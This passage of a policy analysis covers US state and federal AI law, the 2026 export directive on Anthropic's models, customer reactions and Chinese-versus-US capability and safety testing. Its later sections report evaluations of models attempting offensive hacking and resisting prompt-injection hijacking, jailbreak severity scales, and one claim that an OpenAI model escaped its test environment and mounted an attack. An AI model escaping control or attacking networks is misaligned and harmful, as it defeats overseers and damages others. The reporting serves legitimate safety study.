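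Some of their work is still useful. An employer still needs to know which of its tools influence hiring or promotion, and tests for discrimination still matter because companies can be liable under existing discrimination law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the new law divides this liability between a tool's developer and its user according to fault, and voids contract clauses that shield either from liability for its own violations. A developer that relied on such a clause has to rewrite its contracts.

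The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but that date is not certain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) interprets the date as depending on the attorney general finishing the required rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law. A sensible company would list its tools early and wait to word its notices until the rules are final.

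### The threat of preemption

Congress could override all of these laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block states from enforcing such laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the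 president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The order does not excuse companies from obeying state laws, so California can still enforce SB 53 until a court or Congress removes it. A policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in July 2026 does not excuse them either, although under it federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

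Lawsuits are a more serious threat, even before a court rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state rewrote it before any court decided the cases. Skadden thinks the rewrite was probably a response to these federal and legal pressures. So if a company waits for a judgment before changing its plans, the legislature may change the law first.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the federal bill that matters most to frontier developers. A draft the two released in June would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The bill itself would bar states from placing new obligations on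 developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three frontier laws.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along these lines before Democrats take control of the House in January. It is unclear who would decide whether a state law is stronger.

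*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

A company deciding what to build should give less weight to the chance of preemption than to how much of the work it could reuse. In the earlier worked example, a company put off building a compliance system, which cost 10, if the chance of repeal was above 30 percent. That threshold would rise to 50 percent if the company could reuse parts worth 4, and if the reusable parts were worth 7, it should build at once however likely repeal was.

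Incident detection and risk assessments are probably close to that last case. Three states require them, and a federal law would probably require something similar. Under floor preemption, the strictest state would still set the standard. Companies have more reason to wait on the Illinois audits, which do not start until 2028 and which neither of the other two states requires. Colorado's old duty to prevent discrimination was riskier to build for, because a company could reuse less of the work.

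### Self-written frameworks and numerical tests

China's national standard sets the share of a model's sampled output that must be acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and explain in a framework what it will do when a model reaches them. A developer that doesn't follow its framework breaks the law.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody has a good fixed test for catastrophic risk. A 90 percent pass mark may be reasonable for offensive text, but it is far too low for instructions for making a biological weapon. Random sampling would also miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing no failures. Developers need to look for such failures deliberately, and the best methods change as models improve. They can revise their own tests within days,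 while Colorado spent two years on a law that never took effect.

A self-written test is also predictable in that the company knows exactly what it has promised, whereas a Chinese developer can meet every numerical requirement in the standard and still face questions that officials have not published.

But each company has to work out for itself how much it must promise. California requires it to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law gives an example of an adequate answer or has an official approve the framework in advance. A company may not learn that its framework was too vague until an attorney general sues.

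This approach also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that completes nine of ten promised tests has broken its framework, but it could have complied by promising and completing only five. A company can also loosen a threshold that its next model is about to cross, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Public criticism may discourage this, but the laws set no minimum threshold that would prevent it.

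Illinois's auditors may gradually create shared expectations, because they will have to decide whether each developer has "substantially complied". New York's new oversight office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. This could make the duties clearer, but it would also give developers another set of rules to watch. California has been more cautious, requiring its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will cover it.

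## How have US developers and their customers responded?

Large developers had months to prepare for the state laws, but in June 2026 the federal government gave Anthropic no notice and asked OpenAI to change its plans for a model that was nearly ready to launch. Both companies complied, publicly objected to how the government had acted, and promised to work with it more closely.

### Why Anthropic switched off two models for everyone

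The June 2026 directive barred only foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, so in principle Americans could have kept using it. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. A card issued in Ohio may belong to a Brazilian student, and an American may log in from Berlin. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one company may connect the model to an app with thousands of users whom Anthropic never sees. If a service had 10 million foreign users, a check that caught 99 percent of them would still have let 100,000 through.

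The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that as many as 70 percent of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born, and argue that such a ban locks most of them out of their own models. This probably overstates the effect, since foreign-born engineers with US citizenship are not foreign nationals. Still, Anthropic would have had to sort its staff by nationality on a Friday evening while keeping the model running.

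The company kept all its other models available. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order.

The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June was much easier to manage, because a developer can check a short list of organisations but not hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, which began the same day, also relied on a list.

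### What Anthropic promised in return

Anthropic offered government testers early access, staff and computing power, and took on several duties that continue after a launch. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on malicious users before publication. It will also join the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

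Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic did not say how many days of early access the government would get, so its launch planners still have no fixed testing period to schedule.

Anthropic also tried to supply the threshold that Commerce had not given. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of a jailbreak, based on four questions:

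- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many different kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can other people find the technique?

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led to the directive would score low on the first question, because every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. A jailbreak would score high on all four questions if it gave attackers abilities far beyond those of existing tools, enabled many kinds of attack, worked on the first attempt and was already available online.

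A shared scale for jailbreak severity would make the government's reactions easier to predict if officials agreed to use it, but they have not committed to doing so. Developers also have an interest in a scale that makes their own failures look minor. The draft still needs cut-off points, because two laboratories could agree that a jailbreak was "moderate" and disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

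Some of the work will be useful whatever the government does. Anthropic set up a team to watch for reports of serious jailbreaks around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, so not all of its safety spending was a response to the directive.

### OpenAI's staged release

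OpenAI gave the government the names of the partners in its GPT-5.6 preview and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider availability. Quartz (2026) reports that some partners could access the model through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models.

Testing continued during the preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model, and that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI any approval and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

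OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began. The government may not have caused all of that delay, since OpenAI also used the preview to see how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. A developer might have wanted a week or two for that anyway.

OpenAI also published its safety evaluations in stages, releasing a system card with the preview and promising fuller results for the general release. It is working with business customers on ways to match access to the risk posed by each customer, user or task. If that works, OpenAI could open a future model to hospitals and software companies while officials are still examining the model's riskier uses, so a staged release would do less harm to its business.

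Two releases in one summer are too few to show that US laboratories have permanently changed their schedules. OpenAI said it wanted "a repeatable process for future model releases", which suggests that it did not yet have one. In *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, technology analysts at Constellation Research similarly concluded from Fable's return that US approval of frontier models lacked a set process.

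### Lawsuits and calls for a federal law

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, but not over the export controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

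More than eight months after the designation, the company still had no final answer. This makes its choice to negotiate over the export controls in June easier to understand.

Anthropic wants Congress to replace this kind of negotiation with a statute. It argues that the rules "should be codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reversed the company's earlier position in an essay that June, just before the directive. Amodei endorsed binding tests before release, similar to those for medicines, and government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic was therefore asking for stricter rules than the executive order's voluntary system, provided they were also more predictable.

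That position could also help Anthropic commercially, because a company that already employs large testing teams can meet a strict federal standard more easily than a new competitor can. But it would also give the government a permanent power to stop Anthropic's launches, which is a large concession for a modest advantage over start-ups.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to go public in the autumn of 2026, and US law requires companies selling shares to disclose their main risks. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company cited the June export controls and warned that similar actions could follow. Anthropic said such actions could damage its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the final outcome.

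Anthropic also expects that the government might treat it differently from its competitors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possibilities the company gave, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also named the White House's framework for testing models before release as a risk. It still told investors that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy and supporting political groups.

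Zhou (2026) notes in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned of restrictions on serving customers linked to China, which could leave it with fewer potential customers. Future orders could also require new technical controls on who uses Anthropic's models.

Anthropic worried that officials might act against it because of its public positions, a risk that better engineering would do little to reduce. Zhipu and MiniMax gave investors in Hong Kong similar warnings, but about a different problem. MiniMax worried that it might not catch all the output that Chinese rules prohibit.

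The directive does not seem to have delayed the share sale. FutureSearch concluded in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) that the ban barely changed its central forecast, a sale around the end of the year at a value near $1.1 trillion, but made very bad outcomes more likely. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's midpoint. One forecaster's model is weak evidence, but a company that expected serious trouble would probably have waited.

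### Did customers leave?

Fable had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it. Few businesses can have moved much essential work to the model by then, although Hogue-Spears writes that "production workflows went dark overnight". Businesses that had moved work to Fable could go back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The security teams using Mythos 5 had more to lose, because by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at finding software flaws.

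Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's restrictions, but then rebounded, according to the news article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. This dip does not show that customers had lost confidence, because Anthropic could not earn revenue from a model while it was switched off.

Spending data from US businesses show the same pattern. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses the company's business payment records, found that 43.5 percent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up from about 42.4 percent in June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, also from Ramp, put the August figure at 43.8 percent and found that Anthropic's lead had grown. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, from Slash, another payments company, found that Anthropic retook the lead in AI spending from OpenAI in July.

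These figures rule out a mass departure of American customers, but they may miss customers who took precautions. A business that kept its Anthropic account and opened a second one with another supplier would still count as an Anthropic customer. The figures also do not cover buyers in Europe or Asia, who had more reason to worry because of the directive.

Fable sold less well than Anthropic's customer numbers might suggest. Two months after its release, it accounted for 11 percent of what companies spent with Anthropic, and that share had stopped growing, according to Fortune (2026). Some buyers may have avoided it because they feared another shutdown, but its price explains the weak sales at least as well. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5 came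 close to Fable's performance at half the price.

Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to a Ramp breakdown cited by the software developer and blogger Willison. Willison thinks this supports the explanation based on cost, but a buyer who feared another ban would also choose Opus, so payment records cannot show which motive was at work.

Anthropic may have put off other customers with its rule that it must keep Fable customers' data for 30 days. The company introduced the rule to help investigate jailbreaks and admitted that it "carries real costs" with customers.

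### Backup suppliers and contracts

Advisers told buyers to prepare for another shutdown. *First Take*, the research firm Gartner's response to the directive, called reliance on a single model "a fatal liability" and urged technology chiefs to pay for at least a minimum backup. In separate guidance, Gartner recommended that companies make their most important AI systems independent of any one model or provider. Hogue-Spears recommends that companies connect a second supplier to their systems in advance, regularly test switching to it, and have a contract that requires the first supplier to give notice as soon as the law permits.

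A company that wants a backup model needs a second account and software that detects when the first model is unavailable and sends requests to the second. The second model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the company also has to test both on its own work and repeat the tests when either one changes.

Suppose a business loses $20,000 a day without its AI system and would need ten days to switch suppliers in an emergency. A shutdown would cost it $200,000. A tested backup that costs $50,000 a year and prevents the whole loss would pay for itself if the yearly chance of a shutdown were above 25 percent. But if the business could move to an older model from the same supplier in one day, a shutdown would cost it only $20,000. The backup would then not be worth buying for this purpose unless shutdowns happened more than twice a year.

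Other interruptions also give companies a reason to have a backup. The news aggregator Rallies summarises an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, whose organisations had experienced an average of six AI disruptions in two years, some caused by suppliers' price increases. Of the executives, 71 percent said they would find it hard to change their main AI supplier, and 91 percent lacked a clear enough view of which suppliers and models they depended on. Many companies would therefore have to find out what they use before they could arrange a substitute.

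A second American supplier offers less protection against US government restrictions than it seems to, because one policy can affect both suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of facing a federal restriction in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of both facing one in the same year would be 1 percent. If one policy drove both restrictions, the chance could be close to 10 percent. In late June 2026, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were under limits at the same time, although older ones remained available.

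Notice clauses also have limited value. Anthropic had only a few hours between receiving the letter and switching off the models, so even the most generous clause could not have given customers much warning. Terms covering the period after a shutdown, such as refunds or the right to leave a long contract early, would probably help more. Anthropic warned investors that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protection, or to delay or abandon purchases. This suggests that the company expects such demands, but it does not show that buyers have won them.

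The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. A bank with staff in London and New York might have to be able to cut off some employees' access without cutting off the rest.

The Defense Department is the clearest case of a large customer moving away from Anthropic. In June it said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since their dispute began and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune. But the department had itself designated Anthropic a risk, so its move is weak evidence of what ordinary buyers did after the export controls.

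### Did buyers abroad switch?

Foreign developers quickly used the directive in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three releases in June:

- The day after the directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised customers access without borders.
- A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.
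- The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser think none of this was a coincidence. The timing and the slogans may have been deliberate, but training a large model takes so long that Z.ai must have done nearly all the work on GLM-5.2 before the directive. They give no customer numbers for any of the three, so the releases show only that foreign developers saw a chance to win customers.

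The best usage figure in the same article comes from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies. Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the directive, and the article appeared on the day Fable returned, too early to detect a lasting change.

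OpenRouter also measures tokens rather than spending, which exaggerates the commercial importance of cheap models. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as American ones, their 61 percent of the tokens would bring in only about 14 percent of the money. Ramp also found more US businesses adopting cheaper open models that summer, and those businesses had no reason to fear a ban on foreigners.

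Foreign buyers were already uneasy before the directive. In Gartner's (2025) annual survey of more than 2,500 technology executives, 50 percent of those outside the United States expected regional factors to change how they dealt with suppliers, compared with 31 percent of those in the country. Gartner published the survey eight months before the directive, so it provides a baseline but cannot show the directive's effect. It also measured what executives expected to do, and many companies that plan to change suppliers never do.

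The remaining evidence consists of anecdotes and political reactions. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Palantir, a US defence contractor, published a post urging customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". There is still no good measure of how many buyers acted on these concerns.

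Once a foreign buyer is running a copy of GLM-5.2's open weights on its own servers, neither government can switch it off. But the buyer has to pay for those servers and the people who maintain them, and future versions of a Chinese model depend on China's export rules. In October 2026, a change to those rules also took effect the day it was announced.

### Which responses will last

The theory of waiting predicts that companies facing uncertain rules will avoid spending they cannot recover if the rules change. The responses of US developers and their customers differ in how much a company would lose from such a change.

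| Response | Likely duration | Value if federal demands disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak team and new classifier | Lasting | High, because the company still has to prevent misuse |
| Anthropic's staff and computing for government tests | Lasting while the commitments hold | Moderate, because it could use both elsewhere |
| OpenAI's limited preview and experts in Washington | Temporary | Little, but also little to write off |
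| A customer's tested backup supplier | Lasting | High, because it also helps with outages and price rises |
| A foreign buyer's own servers for open models | Lasting | Depends on cost and on the quality of the models |

OpenAI's arrangements fit the theory well. The government had not finished its framework, so OpenAI used staff and a customer list to handle a single release, much like the company in the earlier example that complied by hand. OpenAI could still build a permanent system once it knew the rules.

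Anthropic committed more before the rules were clear. The theory can also explain this, because waiting is attractive only when a company loses little by it, and Anthropic's best models were off the market. Anthropic also limited how much it might regret its spending by choosing things it could reuse.

Pindyck's example of a widget maker, who can wait for the new price before building, applies less well to backup suppliers. A letter like the one to Anthropic takes effect on the day it arrives, so a customer who waits to see whether the government will ban a model cannot prepare a backup in time. Uncertainty about a sudden order can therefore be a reason to spend money early, as with insurance.

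A system for checking users' nationality might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June, but the company did not include one in its commitments. Such a system would be expensive, and honest users might resent having to upload a passport for routine tasks. It would also protect the company only if the next order again divided people by nationality, whereas better safeguards against jailbreaks would be useful under almost any rule.

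## Have stable rules made Chinese companies faster or their models safer?

Chinese developers have worked under the Interim Measures since August 2023, and their best models have generally stayed several months behind the best US ones. It is impossible to tell from public data whether the rules widened or narrowed that gap. The evidence on safety is somewhat clearer. China's tests focus on the content a model produces, and government evaluators found in 2026 that two leading Chinese models would attempt hacking tasks.

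### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, uses a method from school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task so that

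chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The lag is then the time since a US model reached the same ability. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, scored 1,260. With that gap, if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time.

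DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference from CAISI's estimate. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and developers cannot train on unpublished questions.

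The gap seems to have narrowed by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this June model matched GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which looked only at hacking ability, found that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

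Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well below the best US models on hacking tests. K3 gained full control of its target in none of the 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

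Gaps stated as percentages are harder to interpret. The state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. Yet Stanford's AI Index had already found a gap of only 2.7 percent in March. The two presumably measure different things, and neither figure measures how long a Chinese developer would need to catch up. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

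### Why the gap does not measure the effect of the rules

Writers have drawn opposite conclusions about China's rules from the state of its AI industry. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) argues that registration shows how strict central regulation can slow innovation, and compares the number of registered Chinese models with the more than 500,000 open models on the sharing site Hugging Face. That comparison is unfair because anyone can upload a slightly altered copy of a model to Hugging Face, while the Chinese list covers only services that officials have cleared for the public.

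On the other side, Kristy Loke notes in the Asia Society collection by Graylin and colleagues that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all appeared under the Chinese rules. This is good evidence that the rules did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models, but it does not show that the rules helped, since the same companies might have done better without them.

Four other differences between the countries could easily produce a gap of this size:

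- **Chips.** Graylin heard repeatedly in Shanghai that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders. Chinese developers therefore still train most frontier models on foreign chips, through partners abroad, and spend engineering time adapting models to domestic ones.
- **Capital.** The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives private AI investment as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Private investment leaves out state money, which matters more in China.
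- **Learning from US models.** tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown abilities from those it gets from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If distillation matters as much as they suspect, a faster US release can speed up the next Chinese one.
- **Open weights.** Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while the leading US laboratories mostly keep theirs closed. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, so comparisons between the countries partly compare two business strategies.

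The Interim Measures stayed in force while the lag varied between four and 14 months, so they cannot explain most of that variation. They may still have raised or lowered the average lag.

Filing delays may hardly affect these figures, because evaluators generally count from a model's release, and a developer can publish weights or sell to customers abroad while it waits for approval at home. Zhipu released three versions of GLM in the second half of 2025, which would have been difficult if each had needed a four-month review first. A slow review would instead affect Chinese users, who might wait months for a chatbot that foreigners could already use.

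### A study that could separate the effects

The Interim Measures offer researchers a reasonable natural experiment. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the measures apply to public services but not to internal research and use. After August 2023, the new duties therefore applied to only some Chinese AI products, although developers of both kinds had access to the same chips, investors and engineers.

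A researcher could compare how long the two groups took to bring out new versions before and after that date. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| | Months between versions, before | Months between versions, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-facing services | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Business-only services | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Business-only services became faster by two months and public services by one. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rules, the rules made public services a month slower than they would have been. Anyone who looked only at public services would conclude that the rules had made them faster.

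Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, if there are any, and a good one would face several problems. ChatGPT appeared only nine months before the Interim Measures took effect, so the period before the rules is short, and companies could start preparing when the draft came out in April 2023. Many developers sell the same model to businesses and the public, so work done for the filing changes both products. Companies may also have moved into business sales to avoid the filing, which would make the groups less comparable.

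Even a perfect version would measure the effect of introducing the rules, not whether *stable* rules work better than unstable ones, which is the popular claim. To test that claim, a researcher would need companies that faced similar demands with different degrees of certainty. Beijing's reported cut in filing times, from four months to two, might help. If companies there began releasing products sooner than similar companies in provinces where waits had not changed, that would suggest that a faster procedure matters. The researcher would still have to separate the effect of a shorter wait from that of a more predictable one, perhaps by looking at how much waiting times vary within each province.

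### What Chinese and US tests cover

The 31 risks in China's national standard mostly concern content, discrimination and people's rights. None of the standard's numerical tests measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a network by itself or escape its developer's control.

Large US developers test for these dangers under their own policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier safety policy as a set of thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with tests to detect them and safeguards the company promises to add when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's policy has had thresholds for weapons engineering and for AI that carries out AI research on its own. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. The tests include questions about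 dangerous knowledge, long tasks a model performs with software tools, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help.

Companies can weaken policies they wrote themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem. California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal force, but lets the companies set the thresholds.

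Chinese companies have made similar promises. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were among 20 companies that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three had done so, and eight of the 20 companies had not published one. If the eight include the three Chinese companies, five of the other 17 also broke their promise. At home, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments in December 2024 to test models before release and throughout their use. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results. A survey by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations.

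The Asia Society found that leading Chinese developers treat safety as a compliance obligation, which helps explain this. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin found little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and almost none to loss of control among the companies' own priorities. The evidence comes from conversations around one conference, so it may miss work that companies do quietly. Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote another part of the collection, saw a fast-growing safety community, particularly at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

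Both accounts can be right, because a country can have good safety researchers without requiring its companies to use their work. Zhipu has a very long keyword list and no published frontier safety policy, which fits the prediction that companies build specialised systems for rules they expect to last. If stable rules have had that effect, they have directed engineers towards the risks the rules cover, whether or not those are the most serious.

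Several people Graylin met blamed US policy instead, arguing that chip restrictions leave developers with less computing power for safety tests. This is plausible, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips. A shortage of computing power cannot explain why a company would not publish the results of a test it has already run.

### How Chinese models perform in independent safety tests

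In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI first sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, such as requests to develop an attack or evade a defence. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required building a working exploit step by step with software tools, it never refused.

The contrast may reflect how developers train models to refuse. A model trained to refuse forbidden questions may not detect harm in a long technical task that isn't labelled as an attack. China's standard tests refusals with single questions, which would encourage that kind of training, but CAISI's results cannot establish that the standard caused the contrast.

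GLM-5.2 fully answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than the US models, and its answers contained more relevant detail than theirs. CAISI graded how willing the model was to answer, not whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show how useful the answers would be to an attacker. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, and none worked. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open models but not as long as closed US ones.

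These comparisons are imperfect because CAISI tested the models differently. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested US models' safeguards through their developers' services, with the developers' filters on. It did not test Z.ai's own chatbot, which also has filters. CAISI's set-up is realistic for a criminal who can download the weights. Such a person could also retrain the model to stop refusing, so good refusals offer only limited protection in any open model.

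The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In the longest test, K3 had to break into a simulated company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. It got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack.

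So a Chinese model can have weaker safeguards than a US one and still be less dangerous, because it is worse at hacking. Its weaker hacking ability will offer less protection as Chinese models improve.

Strong refusals can also hurt defenders. Loke describes a July security incident at Hugging Face in which defenders turned to GLM-5.2 after a proprietary US model refused to help. Triolo attributes the attack to an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment. If Triolo is right, the incident also shows that testing a US model for dangerous capabilities does not by itself keep it under control.

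### What political control costs

China's political content rules have no close counterpart in the United States. They most directly harm people who want an accurate answer about Chinese politics or history, or who use a product built on a Chinese model. In a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI warned that censorship could pose risks to application developers and consumers.

CAISI (2025) measured how far the answers of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model released in November 2025, agreed with Communist Party talking points. This method detects a model that repeats the official position, but it is less suited to one that refuses to answer or leaves something out. For example, an answer about 1989 might describe China's economic reforms at length and omit the killings in Beijing without containing a false sentence. A full audit therefore has to count refusals and check each answer against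 a list of facts it should include.

An audit should also find out whether a chatbot's refusals come from the model's training or from filters the company adds. Suppose a researcher asks a company's chatbot 200 political questions, then asks a downloaded copy of the same model the same questions. If the chatbot refuses 80 and the copy refuses 30, the filters probably account for about 50 refusals and training for the other 30. A foreign business that runs the downloaded copy avoids the filters but still gets the effects of training. Asking the questions in both Chinese and English would show whether those effects depend on the language.

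CAISI's scores show little sign that political training also makes a model worse at unrelated work in science and mathematics. On a test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, compared with 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5 for GPT-5.5. It scored much lower than both at rewriting programs, with 41.7 percent against 60.7 and 78.0, but political training seems an unlikely cause.

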